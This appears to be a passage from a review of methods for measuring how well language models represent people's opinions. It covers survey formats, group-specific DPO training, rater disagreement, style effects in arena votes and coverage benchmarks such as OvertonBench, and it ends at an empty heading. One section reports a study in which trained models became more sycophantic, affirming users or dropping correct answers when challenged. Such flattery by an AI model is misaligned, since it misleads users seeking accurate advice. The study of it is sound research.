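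Each model gave the same rating in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. Written answers can therefore show a stable tendency across a thousand different templates, although up to half of a model's texts on an issue could still have other ratings.

For 20 of the issues, the researchers compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered yes-or-no questions on the website iSideWith. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, which gives a score between −1 and 1. On average, the models' scores differed from Democratic voters' by about 0.3 and from Republican voters' by about 0.8. On 10 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models leaned against it (around −0.5). The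 voters were volunteers, so the exact differences are less reliable than those from a random sample.

Questionnaires show the same left-leaning tendency. In the 2024 study, both GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass under all ten wordings, even though many individual answers changed. A multiple-choice test may therefore be better at predicting a model's general leaning than its position on a particular issue. *IssueBench* cannot confirm this because it has no multiple-choice version of the same issues.

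Supporters of questionnaires make a similar argument. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the Political Compass Test to collect millions of responses because longer answers would have required too much computation. It also cites David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction across different political tests. But agreement among questionnaires is weak evidence of what models write, because the questionnaires' format may affect the answers to all of them in similar ways.

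The type of question matters too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models 67 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that voters use to compare candidates, and a set of concrete proposals from Swiss referendums. The models looked progressive on the general Smartvote questions and centrist on the referendum proposals, which are the kind of question a user asks a chatbot about an upcoming vote.

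Closed formats are still the norm in the neighbouring field of simulating people's social behaviour with language models. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) reviewed such studies and found that only 11 (21%) included any open text, and only 4 (8%) relied mainly on it for evaluation. Some researchers now use both formats. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which studies how the political framing of a question affects a model's answer, uses a five-point agreement scale because it makes conditions easy to compare. It adds open answers because they are closer to ordinary use and don't make the model choose between agreeing and disagreeing.

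The newest evidence favours testing written answers directly, but most of it is indirect. Recent studies show that realistic prompts reveal stable and sometimes extreme positions, and that changing the test can change the result. The strongest direct comparisons of the two formats still come from two 2023 models. A convincing update would ask current models the same questions in both formats, with several wordings of each, and report how many stances reverse.

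### When the stance holds but the text differs

A survey score might not reveal problems with a model's written answers, even if the model took the same stance in both formats. Suppose a group of disabled residents wants more car-free streets with exemptions, and the model picks that option, so its opinion matches the group's perfectly. When asked for advice, the model might still write three paragraphs about air quality and never mention parking for people with limited mobility.

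In *IssueBench*, on 77 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually also mentioned drawbacks when the prompt asked for a positive text. On 86 issues, it usually added positive points when the prompt asked for a negative text. The texts took the requested stance overall but included views the user had not asked for. Some users may welcome this balance, but it may misrepresent a group that the model is supposed to represent faithfully.

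Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, looked more closely at the content of advice. They transcribed 347 episodes of a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, discusses listeners' personal problems. The transcripts contained 3,023 dilemmas, and the panel recommended or advised against an average of about eight actions for each. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, received only the dilemma and a request for advice. One language model extracted the actions from each reply, and another, Gemma 3 27B, matched them with the panel's. Two actions matched only if they involved the same steps, conditions and people. Gemma 3 27B was also one of the six models tested, so it may have favoured its own replies.

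The researchers computed two scores from the matched actions. Let A be the number on which the model and the panel take the same position, and C the number on which they take opposite positions. The first score is A divided by the total number of actions in both lists, and the second is A / (A + C). Suppose the panel and the model each list eight actions, and four match with the same position. The first score is 4/16 = 0.25 and the second is 1, although the model's reply omits half of the panel's actions. If the model adds eight more actions that the panel never mentioned, the first score falls to 4/24 = 0.17 and the second stays at 1.

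Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average of the two scores, 0.568, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.521. The maximum average is 0.75, not 1, if each action can match only one other, because two identical lists then get 0.5 on the first score and 1 on the second. Mistral Small wrote shorter answers, which the first score rewards. Kostiuk and colleagues observed that larger models often shared the panel's general intent but gave longer, more detailed advice that differed in its specifics.

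A multiple-choice test would probably miss such differences, but the researchers did not run one to check. They argue that fixed options leave out the conditions on which good advice depends. People validated individual steps of the automated scoring, but nobody tested whether the final scores agree with human judgements of the advice. Radio guests may also avoid controversial opinions in public, so their advice is better evidence of what is acceptable to say on air than of Danish opinion as a whole.

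### Rewriting survey questions as chat messages

A compromise is to keep the survey's human answers but rewrite its questions as messages a chatbot user might send. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpinionQA. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, rewrote each question as a message of one or two sentences that raises the topic without listing the options or giving an opinion. The same model then wrote replies of two to five sentences arguing for each option, and a language model judge removed replies that refused or hedged. The researchers dropped questions that had lost an option and split the remaining 1,330 into 1,065 for training and 265 for testing.

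For the question about trust in the local council, the rewritten message might be "I keep hearing complaints about our council. Do you think it can be trusted?" Each reply would argue for a different answer option, from a great deal of trust to none. If most members of a group ticked "not much", the reply written for that option becomes the group's preferred answer.

Rewriting survey answers as free-form replies keeps the real respondents' choices, the poll's sampling and its information about who belongs to which group. It also gives researchers thousands of training examples without new surveys. But no respondent saw the replies, so the data doesn't show how they would have reacted to them. Someone who ticked "not much" because of a planning scandal might reject a paragraph that complains about taxes, and a member of the group might prefer a well-argued reply from the other side.

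Rewriting can also change what a question means. One item in the study asks "Have you reduced your work hours to balance work and family?" The answer "Yes, I have" is a fact about the respondent's life, but the method treats it as a view that a chatbot should argue for. Wang and colleagues kept only 414 OpinionQA questions because many of the others ask for personal information. The newer study uses 1,330, so it probably includes many that do not measure opinions about public issues.

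*Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes methods in which a model first answers a survey question freely and then assigns its own answer to one of the survey's options. The model writes free text, but the final comparison still uses only the chosen option.

### Matching a group's stances

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used their rewritten data to adapt four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 US groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. They compared three methods:

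- A persona prompt told the model which group the user belonged to.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate replies for the group's most common answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on pairs of replies, making the one for the group's most common answer more likely relative to one for another answer, while keeping the model close to its original version.

The training data for each political group contained 28,170 pairs from 939 questions. The researchers left out questions on which Democrats and Republicans had the same most common answer, and applied the same rule to the other groups.

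To score the result, they did not ask the models to write anything. They computed how probable each model found the prepared replies. For a reply r with n tokens to a message x, this is

s(r) = (1/n) × log P(r | x),

the average log-probability per token. Averaging s over the replies for one option gives the option's score, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's stance. If the replies for "not much" average −1.1 and those for "a fair amount" average −1.3, the model's stance is "not much". The opinion match is the share of test questions on which this stance is the group's most common answer. The table gives averages over the four models. The last two columns cover only questions on which two groups had different most common answers.

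| Method | Matches, all test questions | Picks its own group's answer | Picks another group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 29% | 29% |
| Persona prompt | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| DPO | 47% | 41% | 28% |

DPO improved the match for every group on every model. The last two columns show that the models learned something specific to their group and did not just move towards answers that are popular everywhere. But the gains were unequal. The match with Democrats rose from 40% to 53% and the match with Republicans from 35% to 42%, so the gap between them roughly doubled. Women gained about three times as much as men. The weak result for the persona prompt is weak evidence about persona prompts in general, because this one described the user and did not ask the model to answer as a member of the group.

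Even after DPO, the models missed the most common answer on more than half of the questions. The score also doesn't reflect how divided a group is. The test cannot show whether the model would take a side if a user sent the message, because the judge had removed every hedged reply. The model might present both views, as many chat models do, and still get full credit for assigning one prepared reply a higher probability than the others.

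### Side effects of training on stances

The study's main question was whether this training also changes sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers used seven measures, none of which mentioned the group. Three came from replies to 200 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. In each of these posts, the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly. A language model rated how strongly each reply affirmed the poster, how fully it accepted the poster's account, and how much it hedged. The other four measures came from factual questions. In some, the user suggested an answer, which could be wrong. In others, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

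The effects of DPO depended on which group's answers the model was trained on. After training on Democrats' answers, three of the four models affirmed the Reddit authors more than the original models did. After training on Republicans' answers, all four affirmed them less. The groups also differed in how often the models abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 18.5% of questions after training on Democrats' answers and on 25.3% after training on Republicans'. On four of the seven measures, the differences between groups were no larger than chance could explain.

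A single sycophancy score would have hidden much of this, because increases and decreases cancel out in an average. For example, the model adapted to Democrats affirmed authors more but accepted their account of events less. Over all 156 combinations of model, group and method, the average size of the changes was about twice the size of the net change.

DPO improved opinion match more than supervised fine-tuning did in 83% of the comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning reduced hedging in replies for all 52 combinations of model and group, while DPO kept replies close to the original style. The persona prompt barely improved the match, yet it changed the sycophancy measures about as much as DPO did.

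Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. One Reddit user had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The model trained on Democrats' answers told him he was not the bad guy and suggested that his employer might have staffing problems, while the one trained on Republicans' answers stressed workplace policy. The most similar training example came from the question about reducing work hours for family, which the two groups had answered differently. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models may have carried over a moral view from the survey answers, which is different from telling the user what he wants to hear. The similarity does not prove that this example caused the replies.

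The researchers trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Agreement across four models makes the political result more credible, but all four are small by current standards and all the survey data is American. It is unknown whether larger models would show the same side effects.

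## Why is a long answer harder to judge than a ticked option?

Someone who ticks "keep current access" in a survey about car-free streets gives the researcher one piece of information. If they rate a three-paragraph answer on the subject instead, they react to its position, the reasons it gives and leaves out, and its accuracy, tone, length and layout together. The rating is a single number or choice, so the researcher can't tell which of these produced it.

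Ratings also depend on what the rater knows. A resident who drives to a clinic every week will notice that the answer never mentions parking, but other readers may not. A wrong figure for traffic accidents lowers the rating only among people who recognise the mistake. Two groups that want the same policy can therefore rate an answer differently because they know different things.

### The same stance in two styles

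Suppose a model writes two answers about car-free streets, and both recommend expanding them with exemptions for delivery vans and disabled drivers. One is 60 words of plain prose, and the other is 300 words with headings, bullet points and a cheerful opening. If 70% of pensioners choose the short answer and 70% of students choose the long one, the two groups differ in their taste in writing, but a researcher who saw only the votes could easily conclude that they disagree about car-free streets.

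The mistake is harder to spot when the answers also differ in stance. Suppose the answers in favour of expansion are always longer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater picks the pro-expansion answer are then v + w, where v is the effect of its stance and w the effect of its extra length. The researcher can estimate only the sum from these votes. To separate the two effects, the researcher also needs pairs in which the pro-expansion answer is shorter, because the log-odds for those pairs are v − w.

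For example, a group might pick the pro-expansion answer 75% of the time when it is longer and 40% of the time when it is shorter. The log-odds are 1.10 and −0.41, which gives v = 0.35 for stance and w = 0.75 for length. If both answers had the same length, the group would pick the pro-expansion one about 59% of the time. The group leans only slightly towards expansion, and length affects its choices more than stance does. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) uses this kind of design, with test pairs that combine positions from the World Values Survey with styles such as verbosity. It tests reward models, but researchers could also show such pairs to people.

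### Four questions that sound alike

The wording of the question also affects what a rating measures. A researcher can ask which of two answers is better, whether the rater agrees with an answer, whether it represents the rater's view, or whether it is biased. For example, suppose a resident wants to keep current access for cars. Answer X fairly sets out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change, then recommends exemptions. Answer Y argues only for no change. The resident might respond as follows.

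| Question | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | Chosen | Not chosen |
| Do you agree with it? | No | Yes |
| Does it represent your view? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it biased? | No | Yes |

Y wins on agreement, X wins on overall preference and on bias, and the two tie on representation. Agreement is closest to what a survey measures, but an answer that covers several views scores lower on it. Representation suits Overton pluralism, and OvertonBench, a benchmark covered in the next section, relies on it. Bias judgements depend on what the rater considers neutral, so people on opposite sides may both call the same answer biased. Overall preference for an answer depends on the other answer it is compared with, and a group that dislikes both still has to pick one.

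Direct comparisons of these four wordings are hard to find, but related evidence shows that people can judge the same text differently depending on the question. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked people to rate model answers on five qualities. Of the answers participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. A person's answer to one question can also influence their answer to the next, so *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends asking each question in a separate task.

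### How far raters agree on long answers

Researchers noticed these difficulties before chatbots became popular. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) studied a system that wrote paragraph-long answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, compared its answers with one another and with answers written by people. They clearly preferred the human answers, by 68% to 14% in one comparison, so they could detect large differences in quality.

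In interviews, the volunteers described the work as hard. They often didn't know enough about the topic to check the facts, and each pair took about two minutes of careful reading. Both answers were often fluent and similar in style until one drifted off the subject, so a rater who stopped halfway could miss the difference. Answers that were partly right and partly contradictory were especially difficult. Krishna and colleagues suggested simpler tasks, such as ones that reveal a text one sentence at a time.

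Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, tried to solve the knowledge problem by hiring experts in seven fields. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choices in writing. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history on Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

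Here P_o is the share of comparisons on which raters agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. If raters chose each side equally often, P_e would be 0.5, and these values would correspond to agreement on 70% and about 83% of the comparisons. The experts therefore disagreed often, which Xu and colleagues attributed to experts valuing properties such as completeness differently.

The researchers also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times, while crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness and specific detail. The two sets covered different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, someone comparing the votes of two such groups could mistake a difference in expertise for a difference in opinion.

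For factual questions, researchers can raise agreement among raters by training them. *LFQA-E* (2024) gave raters a reference answer for comparison and let them start only once they reached 90% consistency on a practice set. Contested questions have no such reference, and training people to agree would remove the disagreement that a study of groups is meant to measure.

Recent models write much longer texts, and agreement between judges on these remains modest. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts to rank research reports on computer science questions. Each comparison of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each set and gave the same verdict (a preference or a tie) on 55.0% of the resulting pairs. The paper reports 82.9% agreement when pairs on which only one expert declared a tie get half credit. Half credit could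 raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so the higher figure must rest on a more generous count.

Low agreement doesn't always mean that the raters are unreliable. When Hwang and colleagues limited the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality, agreement rose substantially. We should therefore expect the same raters to disagree more when comparing two similar versions of a model than when comparing a good model with a bad one.

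### Length and layout in human votes

Some of the largest collections of human judgements come from arenas, websites where people compare model answers and vote for one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government supports. It examines formatting (such as bold type, lists and headers), length, and language (such as readability and range of vocabulary). Long answers tend to have more headings and lists, so analysing each property separately can count the same effect several times. The study therefore analyses the properties together and finds that many of their associations with votes overlap.

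A ranking that adjusts for style typically has the form

log-odds(i beats j) = θ_i − θ_j + β · (x_i − x_j).

Here θ is the strength of a model, x lists the style properties of its answer, and β gives the weight that voters place on each property. If answers differ only in style, β should account for the result and the θ values should stay the same. An arena called LMArena made this kind of adjustment in 2024, and its ranking changed. *What Wins a Vote?* points out that this did not settle whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. A longer answer may contain more padding or more relevant reasons, and adjusting for length removes credit for both.

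Using a single β to compare groups also assumes that everyone has the same taste in style. If students like lists and pensioners don't, the adjustment will be too small for one group and too large for the other, and the remaining effect of style will look like a difference in which models they prefer. Estimating β separately for each group would help, but it requires enough votes from each and a record of who voted.

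Length probably affects judgments more than formatting does. *WorldPM* (2025), which studies models that predict human preferences, found that adjusting for length affected results on subjective tests more than adjusting for formatting did. But people don't always choose the longer answer. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with human raters on 419 pairs of long answers, and in 248 of them (59%) GPT-4o picked the longer answer while the raters picked the more concise one. Because these figures cover only disagreements, they don't show what people prefer in general.

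Votes on existing answers can show only that a property correlates with winning. An experiment can change one property and keep the rest as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for structure, jargon, length and sycophancy, with 100 questions for each property and 300 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom in each study. It excluded a fifth property, vagueness, from these online studies because judging it often required specialist knowledge.

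Removing all style differences has risks too. Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to one format so that layout would not affect the rankings. The experts tended to rank reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automatic score did, and the researchers suspected that their reformatting was partly responsible.

Whether a preference for a certain style is a source of error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer who wants pensioners to find a chatbot useful needs to know that they prefer short answers. But that preference can distort the results if the evaluation is meant to test whether the chatbot expresses pensioners' views on traffic.

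### A study of 1,095 raters

Ali and colleagues studied how such ratings differ between groups and what happens when developers train models on them. Between September 2024 and January 2025, they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform. Each participant read five prompts, each with a model's answer, and rated every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, with an average of 3.1 raters per pair.

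All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. A small open model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. The results may therefore not apply to ordinary questions or to the more careful answers of commercial chatbots.

The study reports disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but it counts any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Suppose each rater had a 50% chance of choosing one point, a 30% chance of choosing the point next to it, and chances of 10%, 5% and 5% of choosing the other three. Three such raters would differ on about 85% of pairs, although 80% of their ratings would fall on two neighbouring points. The figure shows that unanimity was rare but is little guide to how far apart the raters were.

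#### Differences between groups

The researchers used a regression to estimate how ratings varied with country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. They reduced the scale to three points for this analysis and reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between a group and its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rating | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
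| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

The paper describes the first result as men rating answers 18% less toxic, which overstates the difference. An odds ratio of 0.82 means that if 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of comparable men would. The abstract also gives the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, which is the result for sensitivity.

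Only these seven of the 70 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. The results for men on stereotypical bias, Black participants on sensitivity and people in their fifties on helpfulness are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

#### Training on the ratings

Ali and colleagues then used the ratings to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings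 scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

Black and conservative raters had already given higher ratings for emotional awareness, so they may count more kinds of answers as aware. The experiment therefore does not establish that training on their ratings makes a model less aware. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard, and nobody asked members of each group to judge the model trained on their ratings. The results show that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the model fits the group better.

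Two other experiments tested how to process the ratings. The table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating per pair | 0.229 |
| Majority vote per pair | 0.158 |
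| One rater per pair, at random | 0.146 |
| Only pairs with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping the five-point scale worked about 22% better than reducing it to two points. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, so the result doesn't show how people would have answered if given only two options. The two-point version also dropped every neutral rating, so part of the gap may come from having less data.

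Keeping all ratings worked 53% better than majority voting, which Ali and colleagues took as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging did almost as well, even though it also reduces each pair to one rating and hides who disagreed. Majority voting may simply have done badly because, when three people choose three different points, there is no majority and the procedure picks one of their ratings at random. That would explain why it barely beat using one random rater throughout. Requiring unanimity did worst, but it also discarded most of the data.

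In a fourth experiment, the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, and GRPO, another training method, by 0.020.

### Group difference, individual difference or noise

A disagreement between raters can have several causes. Their groups may hold different views, they may differ as individuals, or one of them may have been tired or undecided and would answer differently tomorrow. Imagine three populations, each half women and half men, rating whether an answer is toxic:

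- In the first, every woman says yes and every man says no.
- In the second, half of the women and half of the men say yes, and each person would always give the same reply.
- In the third, nobody has a settled view, and everyone replies as if tossing a coin.

Three raters drawn at random from any one of the three populations have a 25% chance of all giving the same reply. The disagreement rate is therefore 75% in each population, even though the causes are completely different.

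Knowing each rater's gender helps only a little with a single answer. When a trio from the second or third population includes both women and men, it still splits exactly along gender lines a quarter of the time. With many raters, the first population would stand out. The second and third would still look alike until the researcher asked the same people again and about half of the third population changed their reply.

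Ali and colleagues pooled ratings from all 1,761 pairs, so they could estimate average differences between groups. But these averages would miss a difference if women found some answers more toxic than men did and others less toxic. To know whether a particular answer fits a group, several members of that group need to rate it, and three raters per pair rarely provide this. Black participants made up 12.6% of the sample, so with three random raters, only about 4% of pairs (some 77) would have two or more Black raters.

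The study suggests that the average differences between its groups explain only a small part of the disagreement. It measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The values ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants, and were 0.38 for both women and men. People of the same gender therefore disagreed a great deal, even though the average difference between the genders was small. The value for Black participants is less certain than the others because only pairs rated by at least two Black participants contribute to it.

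Low agreement within a group could reflect stable individual differences or noise. Hwang and colleagues found some signs of stable differences when they compared each expert's overall rankings with their ratings of specific qualities. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. But each expert rated only five or ten sets of reports in this part of the study, so some of these patterns may be noise. To separate the two, several members of each group would need to rate the same answers, and some would need to rate them twice.

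## How can a free-form answer be scored against a group's views?

To score a free-form answer against a group's views, an evaluator has to find out which views people hold on the question and then decide which of them the answer contains. Four methods published in 2026 take these views from different sources: people's votes on one another's statements, Reddit threads, texts that people wrote for the same task, and book reviews.

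### Coverage and validity

Let V be the set of views that people hold on a question, and A the set of views in the model's answer. Two scores compare them:

coverage = |A ∩ V| / |V|

validity = |A ∩ V| / |A|

The vertical bars count the views in a set, and A ∩ V contains the views that appear in both sets. Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. Search engine researchers call these recall and precision, and often combine them in the F1 score, which is 2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity).

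Suppose again that residents hold three positions on car-free streets.

| The answer contains | Coverage | Validity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three positions | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two of the three | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| All three, plus twelve that no resident holds | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

An evaluation needs to measure both coverage and validity, so that an answer gets no credit for invented views and loses credit for missing ones. Scoring only coverage would rank the longest list first, although a model could produce it without knowing anything about the residents. An answer with a single popular opinion would get full marks if only validity were scored.

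Low validity doesn't prove that the model made something up, because V comes from a sample that may miss rare views. Neither score measures whether a view is reasonable, so a false rumour that some residents believe would count like any other view.

### Earlier checks

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) measured coverage by textual entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. It used 3,132 situations, such as taking down the website 4chan, from the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, which lists the values relevant to each situation, such as free speech. Coverage was how many of these values the answer reflected, as judged by an automatic entailment model.

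An entailment test against a list of values takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the list may not match what people think. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that the list does not come from real human data. Poole-Dayan first tried entailment but gave it up after about a month because it failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims. For example, "Closing the centre would clean the air, but only if the buses ran later" contains a benefit and a condition, so a yes-or-no judgement about whether it supports closure loses information.

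*Modular Pluralism* also had people and GPT-4 choose the more pluralistic of two answers. These comparisons can rank answers but don't show how much each one leaves out. If people hold six views on a question, an answer that includes two of them ranks above an answer that includes one, even though both omit most of the views. Readers who know only three of the views can't notice that the other three are missing.

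### Asking people whether an answer represents them

OvertonBench, the benchmark that Poole-Dayan and colleagues built, avoids this problem by asking each participant only about their own view. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, with a mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and party supporters similar to the country's. They used 60 questions. Fifteen were political and came from Model Slant, a dataset about perceived political bias, while 45 were about values and everyday life and came from PRISM, a dataset covered in the next section. Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant did three things:

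1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented their view, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, mostly by other participants.

The researchers identified the views from the votes, which they coded as 1, −1 and 0. They clustered people who had voted alike, using an algorithm adapted from Polis, an online platform for large public discussions. Nobody votes on every statement, so the algorithm compares people only on the statements they have in common. It does not fix the number of clusters in advance. The researchers tried many settings for each question and kept the one with the highest silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

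Each cluster counts as one view, and an answer covers that view if the cluster's members rate the answer at least 4 on average. An answer's coverage is the fraction of clusters it covers, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the questions. A weighted version counts each cluster in proportion to its share of participants.

For example, one question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and participants' votes produced six clusters. Suppose an answer covers the view that stricter laws would reduce violence (61%) and a mixed position that accepts both regulation and gun rights (5%). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. The researchers present this as a hypothetical, but OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores on the question. The other seven models covered none of the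 six views.

#### What the scores show

Across the 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and about 0.41. Only Gemma 3 27B, which scored lowest, differed from the average by more than chance could easily explain. Even if a view counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the score would be 0.69. The table gives results for four of the models, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

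| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 on values and daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

DeepSeek V3 did best overall but worst of the eight models on the political questions, where o4-mini came first. o4-mini also came first in an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 participants and 30 questions. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers include. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, but three newer ones (GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro) got similarly low scores on the political questions, from 0.19 to 0.35. Those scores came from an automated judge, which a later section covers.

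The weighted scores were also low, averaging 0.48. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Models therefore often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large clusters may vary more, which would make a mean of 4 harder to reach. People who share an opinion can still disagree about whether a text expresses it.

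#### Coverage and neutrality

Since 15 of the questions came from Model Slant, the researchers could compare coverage with how politically neutral people had found the same models. Across the seven models in both datasets, the correlation was −0.41, so models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral. The model with the highest coverage, o4-mini, was the second most slanted on the Model Slant leaderboard.

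This could happen if no reader objects to a vague centrist answer, even though it represents nobody's views, while every reader finds something to call biased in an answer that clearly states several positions. But seven models are far too few to establish a trade-off. If coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear by chance about a third of the time. The result does show that a developer can't assume a neutral-sounding model covers many views.

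#### Weaknesses of the clusters

Some clusters are tiny. Of the three clusters for the question on trans rights, DeepSeek V3 covered one with 17% of participants and Llama 3.3 70B covered one with 81%. That leaves about 2% for the third, or one person out of roughly 60. Both models received an unweighted coverage of 0.33, although Llama's answer satisfied a group almost five times as large. Neither could have scored 1 without also satisfying that one person. One person holding a view doesn't show that it has the evidence or public support that Sorensen and colleagues expect of a reasonable view.

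The boundaries between clusters are also uncertain. One question, about firing government workers, produced 19 clusters from about 60 people. The average silhouette score was 0.38, which the researchers describe as moderate separation with some overlap. In support of the clusters, they report that participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from others. But the algorithm formed the clusters from these same votes, so some of this gap was guaranteed. Having each cluster vote on new statements would be a better test.

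Poole-Dayan and colleagues also define a view as covered if a majority of the people who hold it feel represented, but they calculate coverage from the mean rating. If five members give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, a majority feels fully represented, but the mean is 3.4 and the view counts as not covered. The researchers lowered the threshold in steps to 3.6 to see whether the ranking of models would change. The top three models stayed the same, but the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which means about 5 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places.

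OvertonBench has no validity score, so including views that no participant holds lowers a model's score only if the padding makes raters feel less well represented. The researchers say they still need to study how length and hedging affect the ratings.

### Checking off opinions from online discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, a method that measures validity without needing new participants for every model. Its human views come from WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts.

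The method splits each comment into single opinions. For example, "Nice idea, but my mother can't walk to the clinic, and who pays for the barriers?" would become three: car-free streets are a good idea, some people need to be driven, and the cost is a problem. The method then clusters similar opinions from the whole thread and summarizes each cluster. These summaries form the checklist V. A language model judges whether an answer expresses each one, and the researchers report precision, recall and F1. Like *Modular Pluralism*, the method uses an entailment check, but its checklist comes from what people wrote. Splitting comments also avoids some of the problems caused by sentences that make several claims.

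#### How reliable is the matching?

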